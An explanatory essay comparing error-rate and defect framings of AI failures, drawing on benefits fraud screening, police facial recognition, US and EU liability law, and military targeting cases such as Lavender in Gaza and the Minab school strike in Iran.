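# Acceptable error rates and legal defects: how institutions and their critics describe AI failures

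## What does it mean to call an AI failure an error rate or a defect?

Organisations use automated systems to pick military targets, read medical scans, score borrowers, remove online posts and answer questions from the public. When one of these systems makes a mistake that harms people, the organisation and its critics often describe it so differently that they seem to be discussing separate things.

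In an invented case, a benefits agency uses a program to screen a million claims a year for fraud. The program flags a cleaner who has declared all her earnings, the agency stops her payments, and she falls two months behind on her rent before an official clears her. An agency spokesman says that the program is 99% accurate, that screening on this scale always produces some wrong flags, and that her case falls within the expected range. The cleaner says she had sent in her payslips and nobody opened them before stopping her payments. She wants to know who decided that and who will pay the arrears.

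The spokesman uses error-rate framing. He describes a failure as one of an expected share of mistakes and judges it by how large that share is. The cleaner uses defect framing. She describes a failure as a breach of a duty or standard, for which someone owes an explanation, a remedy or a penalty. Both may have their facts right, because they are answering different questions. The agency, as the operator (the organisation that runs the system or acts on its output), described how the program performs over a million claims, while the cleaner asked what the agency owes her in this one. An agency could owe her the arrears even if its program is excellent, and its program could be too inaccurate to keep even if it compensates every victim promptly.

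The gap between the two questions comes partly from how engineers build these systems. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) note that common training methods and performance measures both rely on averages, and a good average doesn't guarantee a good result for a particular person. They argue that people have a right to be an exception. Before applying a rule to someone, a decision-maker should take care to exclude the possibility that it does not fit her, and should take more care the worse the harm could be. She does not have to prove that the rule got her wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) draws on moral philosophy to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that because everyone wrongs others at some point, responsibility lies largely in how the wrongdoer responds afterwards. On that view, the spokesman can be right that mistakes are unavoidable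 and still not have answered the cleaner's complaint.

### One system, several error rates

The phrase "99% accurate" can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 of the million claims are fraudulent. The base rate, which is the proportion of all cases examined that have the feature being looked for, is then one in a thousand. Suppose also that the program has 99% sensitivity, meaning it flags 99% of the fraudulent claims, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of the honest ones unflagged. The results would be as follows.

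| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Passed over | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 honest claims that the program flags are false positives. The 10 fraudulent claims that it misses are false negatives. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 990 out of 10,980, or 9%. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged claims that are honest, is 91%. The false omission rate, the share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent, is 10 out of 989,020, or about one in 99,000.

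So the spokesman is right that the program decides 99% of claims correctly, and a lawyer for the claimants would also be right that 91% of its flags are wrong. The figures differ because the spokesman measures errors as a share of all claims, while the lawyer measures them as a share of flagged claims.

The base rate does most of the work here. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

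If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same program would make 99,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, and its false discovery rate would drop to about 8%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is low. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.9% of the original million claims correctly, a higher accuracy than the agency's program, but it would catch no fraud.

British police forces have had this argument over live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. University of Essex researchers studied trials by London's Metropolitan Police and found significant flaws, according to the university's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019). The force put its error rate at 0.1%, and the researchers put it at 81%. As a privacy advocate explained to the technology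 news site Verdict, the police had divided the number of wrong matches by the number of people scanned, while the researchers had divided it by the number of matches the system reported.

The technology has since improved considerably, but the choice of denominator still matters as much. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were true, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of the total. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the rate as 0.0003%, because it divides the ten by more than three million faces scanned. In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026 and received one alert, which was wrong, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London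 stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. That is again 0.0003% of faces scanned, but 100% of alerts. One alert is too few to reveal much about the software, and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the trial still had only one false match after 500,000 faces. The two deployments differ mainly in how many wanted people the cameras identified.

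The right denominator depends on who is asking. A passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly stopped needs the rate per face, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert. Neither rate covers false negatives, which are hard to count in the street because the police would have to know which wanted people had walked past unnoticed.

Operators and critics both switch between framings. The Metropolitan Police gave more than a rate and accounted for all ten people wrongly flagged. Officers never stopped four of them, spoke to the other six for under five minutes, and arrested nobody because of a false alert. Big Brother Watch's legal and policy officer used a percentage, saying in the group's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) that it was "disturbing" that 80% of the people wrongly flagged (eight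 of the ten) were Black. The force replied, as quoted in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

### Three kinds of error

The word "error" covers at least three kinds of mistake: scattered mistakes, systematic faults and failures to check. Saying that a mistake falls within the expected range does not identify which kind it was.

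Scattered mistakes are those nobody could have predicted individually. The cleaner's irregular hours may have happened to resemble those of people who hide their earnings. As Cen and Raghavan observe, a decision-maker who could identify the exceptions in advance would correct the rule for them. Because people can know beforehand only roughly how many such mistakes to expect, a rate describes them well, and the sensible comparison is with the error rate of whatever the agency would do without the program.

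A systematic fault repeats whenever the same conditions recur. If the program that flagged the cleaner counts wages twice for anyone with two employers, it will flag the next person with two jobs as well, and one repair would protect them all. An overall rate hides this kind of fault by averaging it with many easier cases. Scott's *When AI Performance Becomes a Legal Dispute* gives the example of a clothing-size tool that a vendor might sell as "90 percent accurate" although it fails for the garments that customers return most. In a more serious example, POST reports that tests in 2025 of a widely used algorithm for searching stored police photographs showed a higher rate of false positives for Black and Asian faces.

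Scale makes repetition worse. If one employer's recruiter undervalues a candidate, another recruiter may not, but Cen and Raghavan warn that if many employers use the same hiring software, the same person may lose out again and again. The technology writer Om Malik drew the same contrast in an April 2026 essay about a different excuse. He had seen three recent software incidents, two of them at the AI developer Anthropic, blamed on one-off human error. He wrote that a human slip usually stays local, while a model that has learned something wrong can repeat the mistake everywhere people use it. Even so, an organisation where one tired engineer can cause a major breach may itself have a systematic fault.

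A failure to check is a human lapse, and it can happen even when the software performs exactly as its makers promised. In November 2026 the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales reported on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored photographs. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Such a match should have prompted further enquiries before any arrest. Accuracy figures for the algorithm and the benefits program don't measure whether officers make those enquiries or officials open the payslips.

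Systematic faults and failures to check fit the defect framing better because in both cases someone could have found and fixed a particular cause. Operators still need error rates to find these problems. An agency that never counts its wrong flags by type of claimant will not discover the trouble with second jobs. But an operator that quotes the rate and stops looking can miss them too, because a single wrong flag looks much the same from outside whatever kind of error produced it.

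*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) illustrates this difficulty with an imagined tumour detector that is 94% accurate. If the detector misses tumours at the promised rate, its developers can excuse every miss as expected. If it does markedly worse, they can blame a "bug", a word that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum said in 1996 makes programming errors sound like natural hazards. In either case, no individual patient gets an answer. The paper adds that the 6% error rate also results from human decisions. In many systems, for example, the operator sets the score above which the system raises a flag, and a higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives. People also stop seeing an error as unavoidable and start to regard it as sloppy work once better tools for catching it exist.

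### Products that do not work

Quoting an error rate usually implies that the product basically works and only occasionally fails. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue against assuming this in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. From a database of over 800 AI controversies, they selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. Some of the products attempted the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered. Idaho, for example, set disability assistance with a formula whose builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records as faulty. Other products broke down in use, or their sellers overstated what they could do. The invented cleaner has many real counterparts in Michigan, where a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and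 the state took two years to clear him.

Raji and colleagues complain more sharply that critics and regulators too readily assume the products work. People who audit hiring software for bias commonly check whether it selects protected groups at a rate at least four-fifths of that for others, but rarely ask whether it can pick good employees. Writers on ethics worry about the misuse of powerful systems and neglect the harm that ineffective ones do. Raji and colleagues grant some exceptions, among them the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software. They also concede that no model can handle every unusual case, but they are concerned with more basic failures. They argue that people can weigh a product's drawbacks against its benefits only if it works, and that a product that doesn't work should not be on sale.

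The collection cannot show how common such products are, because it contains failures and no count of the systems that worked. Many AI systems have also become far more capable since 2021. The argument about assumptions does not depend on how common the failures are, but it does need some test of what "working" means, and the paper acknowledges that it has no precise definition. The benefits program shows why "working" is hard to define. Its software works very well for choosing which claims an official should read, since it narrows a million claims to 10,980 and keeps 99% of the fraud. But the agency chose how to use the software, and using it as grounds for stopping someone's money is indefensible because it is wrong about ten times in eleven.

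### What a known rate can prove

An operator that defends itself by quoting an error rate also reveals that it expected the errors. The agency knew, or could easily have calculated, that its program would flag nearly 10,000 honest people a year. If an official spent half an hour checking each of the 10,980 flags before stopping any payment, the work would take 5,490 hours, or roughly three full-time staff. Since so few staff could have done the checks, "we expected some mistakes" starts to sound like an admission of fault.

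Raji and colleagues describe a household example, a smoke and carbon monoxide detector from Nest Labs that owners could silence with a wave of the hand. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, so some accidental silencing was bound to happen. They attribute the failure to the lack of a safeguard against it, and the product was recalled in 2014. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies similar reasoning to lawyers who file documents containing citations that an AI system invented. If fabrication follows from how these systems work, the paper argues, it is a foreseeable engineering risk, and the lawyer who signs the filing cannot claim to be surprised by it.

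How much this matters in court depends on the kind of liability. Negligence is legal fault for failing to take reasonable care. In a negligence case, a known error rate can help the injured person by showing that the operator foresaw the harm, but it may also help the operator by showing that it took the trouble to measure. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so evidence of the operator's care is irrelevant. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recommends considering strict liability for some AI harms, because an injured person may be unable to find the careless act inside an opaque system.

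Critics sometimes treat a high error rate as proof of a defect. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits in which roughly 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful, and compares this with the defect rates that trigger federal oversight of food and drugs. The comparison is loose, since "potentially harmful" is a much wider category than contaminated medicine. It also assumes that someone has set a limit. Aviation has a limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction had yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, so an operator that calls its own rate acceptable has no public figure to compare it with.

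## When does the law accept a rate of failure, and when does it not?

Courts have long judged failures without any official limit on how many there may be. In a negligence case, they compare the harm a failure does with the cost of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand put that comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Call the probability of an accident P, the loss it would cause L, and the burden of a precaution against it B. Someone who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

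B < P × L.

Suppose that software for parking cars causes a collision in 3 of every 100,000 uses, and that a $2 million fix would cut this to 1. Over 10 million uses, the fix would prevent 200 of 300 collisions. If the average collision costs $20,000, the fix saves $4 million, so the company has a duty to make it. If the average collision costs $5,000, the fix saves only $1 million, and the company may leave the software as it is.

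The failure rate is the same in both versions, so the rate alone can't show whether the company was negligent. The total harm can't either, because the relevant harm is only what a particular precaution would have prevented. At $8,000 each, the 300 accidents would cost $2.4 million. That is more than the fix would cost, but the fix would prevent only $1.6 million of the harm. If an operator gives only its error rate, the court still needs to know how much it would cost to lower it.

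In practice, few courts do the calculation in Hand's formula. Juries usually hear about what a reasonable person would have done, and Hand himself wrote that judges can seldom put numbers on the formula's quantities. He also refused to let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although most tugs of the time had none either. An operator therefore can't count on the defence that its AI fails about as often as everyone else's.

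Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies the Hand test to companies that rely on AI. He compares them with doctors, whom the law does not expect to save every patient. A company is negligent if it chose a system plainly unsuited to the job, or skipped extra training or human checks that would have been a small burden for the improvement they brought. If nobody can check individual outputs, negligence depends on whether the company should have adopted the system and kept using it. Herbosch would hold people who supervise routine tasks to a slightly lower standard, because attention drifts and too many warnings teach people to ignore the important ones. He also says a company may sometimes be negligent for not using AI that does the work better than people.

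### The one bad bottle

If the fix costs too much, negligence law leaves the people whose property the parking software damaged to bear their own losses. Under the rule for manufacturing defects, the seller would have to pay. A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the product's intended design. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that many courts follow, makes the seller liable for such a defect "even though all possible care was exercised". A bottler whose inspectors miss one cracked bottle in ten million must pay the person whom that bottle cuts, however carefully it runs its factory.

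This is strict liability, which does not forbid a rate of failure. The bottler can keep selling bottles that fail at the same rate as long as it pays for the breakages. If strict liability applied to the parking software, a company that only wanted to save money would make the decision about the fix that negligence law requires. At $20,000 per accident, it would make the fix, because the fix and the remaining accidents would cost it $4 million, against $6 million without the fix. At $5,000 per accident, it would not, because it would spend $2.5 million with the fix and $1.5 million without. The two rules differ in who bears the loss from the accidents that still happen.

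| Average cost of an accident | Does the company make the fix? | Accidents that still happen | Loss left with victims under negligence | Loss the company pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Yes | 100 | $2 million | $2 million |
| $5,000 | No | 300 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The table assumes that the company knows its failure rate and that every victim sues successfully under strict liability. It would take evidence about real companies to show whether they behave this way.

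### Where a wrong AI output fits

When the parking software reverses a car into a neighbour's wall, it is hard to identify a faulty unit, like one bad bottle in a batch. Every other car runs the same software, and its developers expected it to hit a wall now and then. Herbosch explains that a harmful output is not enough for product liability, because the claimant has to show that a defect caused the harm. US law does not class errors that come from a system's inherent imperfection as manufacturing defects, so claimants usually have to argue that there was a design defect, a flaw that every unit shares. American courts use two tests for design defects.

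The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula. The claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For the parking software, the $2 million fix is the alternative design. Other alternatives might be better training data, a screen that makes it easier for the driver to step in, or a product without AI. Proving this can be expensive. The victim of a self-driving car crash, for instance, would need to show that the developer should reasonably have anticipated and tested for that kind of crash, and the kinds of crash a developer could test for may be endless.

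Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but it is far from clear what an ordinary consumer expects of a system everybody knows is imperfect. Makers can also influence what buyers expect. If the manual states that the software hits something 3 times in 100,000, a buyer can hardly claim to have expected perfection. A neighbour whose wall is hit never saw the manual, but Herbosch notes that an effective warning has to reach the product's users and supervisors, not the person the product harms. Some courts use one test and some use both, but under either, a maker can lawfully sell a product that sometimes fails.

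Herbosch thinks this leaves victims with too much of the loss, and he suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument depends on how one defines the product. If the product includes the learning algorithm and the whole training process, the choice of data is part of the design. But one could also define the product more narrowly, as the finished set of numerical parameters that turns an input into an output. Training is then the manufacturing process and the data are a material, so bad data are like bad steel. Strict liability would then apply in many cases. Herbosch expects this to push developers to improve their systems and make them easier to explain. He would make exceptions where the company using the system took an informed and voluntary risk, or where the system brings large benefits to people other than its makers and users.

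The proposal is most convincing when something went wrong by accident. If the developer's specification called for correctly labelled pictures of walls and a contractor mislabelled 5,000 of them, the finished software departs from what the developer intended. The proposal works less well when a developer deliberately bought a small, cheap set of pictures, because that developer got the product it designed. A court could still call the set "inadequate", but it would first have to decide how many pictures were enough, which brings back the argument about reasonable cost that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

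Herbosch concedes that he knows of no established case law that treats training data this way, and he finds the distinction between design and manufacture somewhat forced when applied to AI. He also accepts that bad data are only one source of wrong outputs. In a later article, *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, he attributes unpredictable outputs to the method itself, because the programmer lets the system find a procedure for reaching decisions in statistical patterns instead of writing one. Some errors will therefore remain however good the data are. For those he offers a second way to find a defect, which is to apply the risk-utility test strictly, so that a court would ask whether the company should have left the job to people.

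A claimant who proves a defect must also prove that it caused the accident, and here an expected error rate helps the defendant. The parking software would have caused 100 accidents even with the fix. There were 300 without it, so the chance that the missing fix caused any particular accident is two in three. If a court accepts such figures, that meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". But if the fix would only have cut the accidents to 200, the chance falls to one in three, and all 300 claimants could lose, even if the fix was cheap and the company was plainly negligent to leave it out. Some courts deal with a similar problem in medical malpractice by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would extend that approach to medical AI. For other cases, he suggests either extending it further or shifting the burden of proof.

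### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), avoids part of this dispute because it has one test for every kind of defect. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Because the test is what a person is "entitled" to expect, a court considers what people may fairly demand, whatever a particular buyer expected. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the foreseeable uses and any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. It may not find a product defective solely because a better one has come out.

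The directive lists software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A legal news notice, DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), cites a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under their control, or from their failure to supply a safety update. They can't contract out of liability to the injured person, or reduce it by showing that someone else, such as an operator who failed to check the output, was also at fault.

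Several provisions address the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complicated system. A claimant who has put forward a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but the court must presume that the product was defective if

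- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary conditions caused the damage.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive technical or scientific difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

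A medical program that misses one faint tumour in a hundred is harder to call defective than a car that reverses into a wall, because the program's maker can reply that nobody is entitled to expect it to find every tumour. The directive does not settle whether an error within the expected rate is a defect, but an earlier ruling shows that an unusually high rate can be. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators sold by Boston Scientific, some series of which had an abnormal risk of failure. It held, under the 1985 directive, that a court could treat every device in such a series as defective without proof that the one in a given patient was faulty.

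A manufacturer may escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for an error whose frequency the manufacturer had measured and published.

The directive's main limit is that it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. The cleaner whose benefits stopped, or someone denied a loan because of a wrong score, would usually have lost only money and would need another law to sue under.

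EU directives work through national laws, and many countries are late with theirs. Around August 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no progress that the firm could find. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November and scheduled the vote for 25 November, but the law would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the EU deadline, according to the Swedish parliament's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't rely on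 the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

National laws may differ a little even after that. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on undiscoverable defects, an option the directive leaves open. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for technically difficult cases, but it is less certain that the directive permits this.

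### A declared level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, treats failure as a rate. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant ways of measuring them (European Commission, *Article 15*). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses.

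The article sets no number. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to a system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 15 leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The choice of measure will matter, because the supplier of the benefits program could truthfully declare the spokesman's 99% and leave out the 91% of flags that are wrong. The declaration goes to the organisation that uses the system, and Article 15 does not require anyone to pass it on to claimants.

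No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union amended the act in July 2026, and the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas the act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing EU product laws. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

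Once the duty applies, a declared rate could help either side in a product liability case. A manufacturer could point to it as part of the instructions, which a court must consider when deciding how much safety people were entitled to expect. A claimant could show that the system did worse than its maker declared. If courts treat Article 15 as a mandatory safety requirement, a claimant who proves that a system didn't meet it could also rely on the directive's presumption of a defect.

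### Statistics and the single case

An older dispute concerns whether any rate, however accurate, should decide what happens to one person. The law professor Laurence Tribe took it up in "Trial by Mathematics" (*Harvard Law Review*, 1971). In 1968, California's Supreme Court had overturned a robbery conviction in which the prosecutor multiplied together invented probabilities for details such as a blonde ponytail, a beard and a yellow car, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would match the description. Other scholars had proposed teaching juries to use probabilities properly. Tribe thought that even correct calculations would do damage, because jurors would give numerical evidence too much weight and other evidence too little.

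In one of his examples, a blue bus hits a man who can't say whose bus it was. One company runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town, so on the figures alone it is 80% likely to be responsible, and the man should win. But if courts always reasoned this way, the company would pay for all the unexplained accidents, including the 20% that other operators caused. The owners of the damaged walls are in much the same position when their only evidence is that the missing fix caused two accidents in three.

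Tribe's objection was more fundamental in criminal cases. He accepted that any system of trials will convict some innocent people, but he saw a great moral difference between a jury that tries to reach the right verdict and sometimes fails, and one that convicts a defendant while consciously accepting a fixed risk that he is innocent. The cleaner and the agency's spokesman are divided over something similar. She might forgive an official who had read her payslips and misunderstood them, but the agency stopped her money because of a flag that it could have known was probably wrong. However, witnesses make mistakes too, and refusing to put a number on a risk does not reduce it. Tribe's argument is also much stronger against using a rate to decide one person's guilt than against using it to choose a procedure for everyone.

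The US Supreme Court used rates for that second purpose in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the probable value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. This is close to Hand's comparison, with a hearing as the precaution. The Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two, reasoning that disability decisions rest largely on medical reports, that he could have a hearing later and recover the missed payments, and that rules of procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

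The parties in that case also disagreed about which decisions to use in calculating the reversal rate. The rate was 58.6% among certain appealed decisions, but only 3.3% overall. The Court said that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well. The dissenters pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. That same year, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court's calculation left out the dignity of the people whose cases officials decide.

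The test does not always favour the government, however. If the cleaner's case came before an American court, the judge would weigh her rent against the 5,490 hours that officials would need to check every flag. At $30 an hour, those checks would cost about $165,000 a year, or less than $17 for each of the 9,990 honest claimants whom the program flags. The agency would also have to defend a procedure in which 91% of the flags are wrong, whereas the government in Eldridge's case could point to medical evidence that the Court considered reliable.

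## How are wrong targets explained when militaries use AI?

George Eldridge could have recovered his missed payments if officials had been wrong about him, but an air strike can't be undone, so safeguards against a wrong decision have to work beforehand. Armies now use AI before strikes, mostly to sort intelligence and suggest targets for people to approve. Two cases show how differently they explain wrong targets. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers described an error rate that the army had measured and accepted, though the army denied using the system that way. After American missiles hit a school in Iran, US officials called the strike a mistake and gave no expected error rate.

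### Lavender's 10%

In *Lavender*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported what six Israeli intelligence officers said about using AI to choose targets in Gaza. The intelligence division Unit 8200 had built a system called Lavender to search large amounts of data for likely members of Hamas or the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the officers said it listed as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war.

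According to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), Unit 8200 cross-checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. The army then approved Lavender for large-scale use. The +972 report describes the sample as several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, so the other 10% would be a false discovery rate.

One officer defended accepting those errors by saying that in wartime nobody wants to use manpower on a junior militant, so "you're willing to take the margin of error" and live with the risk of attacking by mistake. Another trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. A third felt like no more than "a stamp of approval", spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day.

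Abraham reports that reviewers usually spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was male. This could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that it had marked the wrong man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The half-hour check that would have protected the cleaner from the benefits agency would have taken 18,500 hours for the same list.

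Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, which is a rough estimate of how many names on the list were wrong. The number of people the army killed by mistake cannot be worked out from this estimate, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked, and the officers did not say how many of those men it killed.

The estimate of 3,700 wrong names is itself uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 names. The rate also applies only to the system as it was when Unit 8200 tested it. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broader definition, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. If the checkers counted any link to Hamas as a correct result, their error count would have left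 out many people whom the law of war usually protects as civilians.

Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put the membership of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Even if Lavender had found every member, its list of 37,000 names would have included at least 7,000 other people, or 19%. Some of those others would have belonged to Islamic Jihad, and the membership estimates are rough, but the gap is wide enough to make a 10% error rate look too low.

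The 10% figure also leaves out the people who died alongside the target, so a strike that killed the right man and 15 of his relatives and neighbours would not count as an error. The officers said the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home, typically with unguided bombs, and two said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in such an attack.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. So the military has not publicly defended a 10% error rate. The figure comes from its officers, who spoke anonymously, and critics have used it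 mainly to accuse the military.

The most important disagreement is about the human review. If analysts examined each name afresh, as the army's account implies, they could have removed many of Lavender's errors before any attack. But if they only checked that the target was a man, decisions to kill were wrong about as often as the software was.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during morning classes. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) describes what was known a month later. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off, opened public entrances, painted the walls blue and pink, and marked out a sports field. Orenstein, a retired US Army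 lawyer, counts three strikes, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had reportedly gathered the pupils after the first.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut* cites Iranian officials, who gave at least 175 dead, most of them children. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a Bloomberg investigation in September found that at least 123 children died. Erfan's article, a partisan newsletter's retelling of that investigation, gives a total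 of more than 150 dead. The research group Airwars, which recorded the victims' names and ages, gives more than 100 schoolchildren in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly drew up the coordinates from that entry. An analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. Staff looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

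The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Old imagery can't be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Erfan describes a satellite image from 2018 that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both accounts are right, even the outdated imagery showed a school. More seriously, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency",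 in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

### Blaming the software, and blaming people

The role of AI in the strike is harder to establish. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a program by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. It can also suggest and help rank targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the analysts. They said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and that a simple internet search could have prevented it.

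Bloomberg's sources later described a larger role for Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff compile and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The two accounts are compatible. People had left a wrong entry in the database, and others may then have relied on Maven to catch it, a task Palantir says it was not responsible for. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the findings he describes, which also include bad intelligence and staff cuts.

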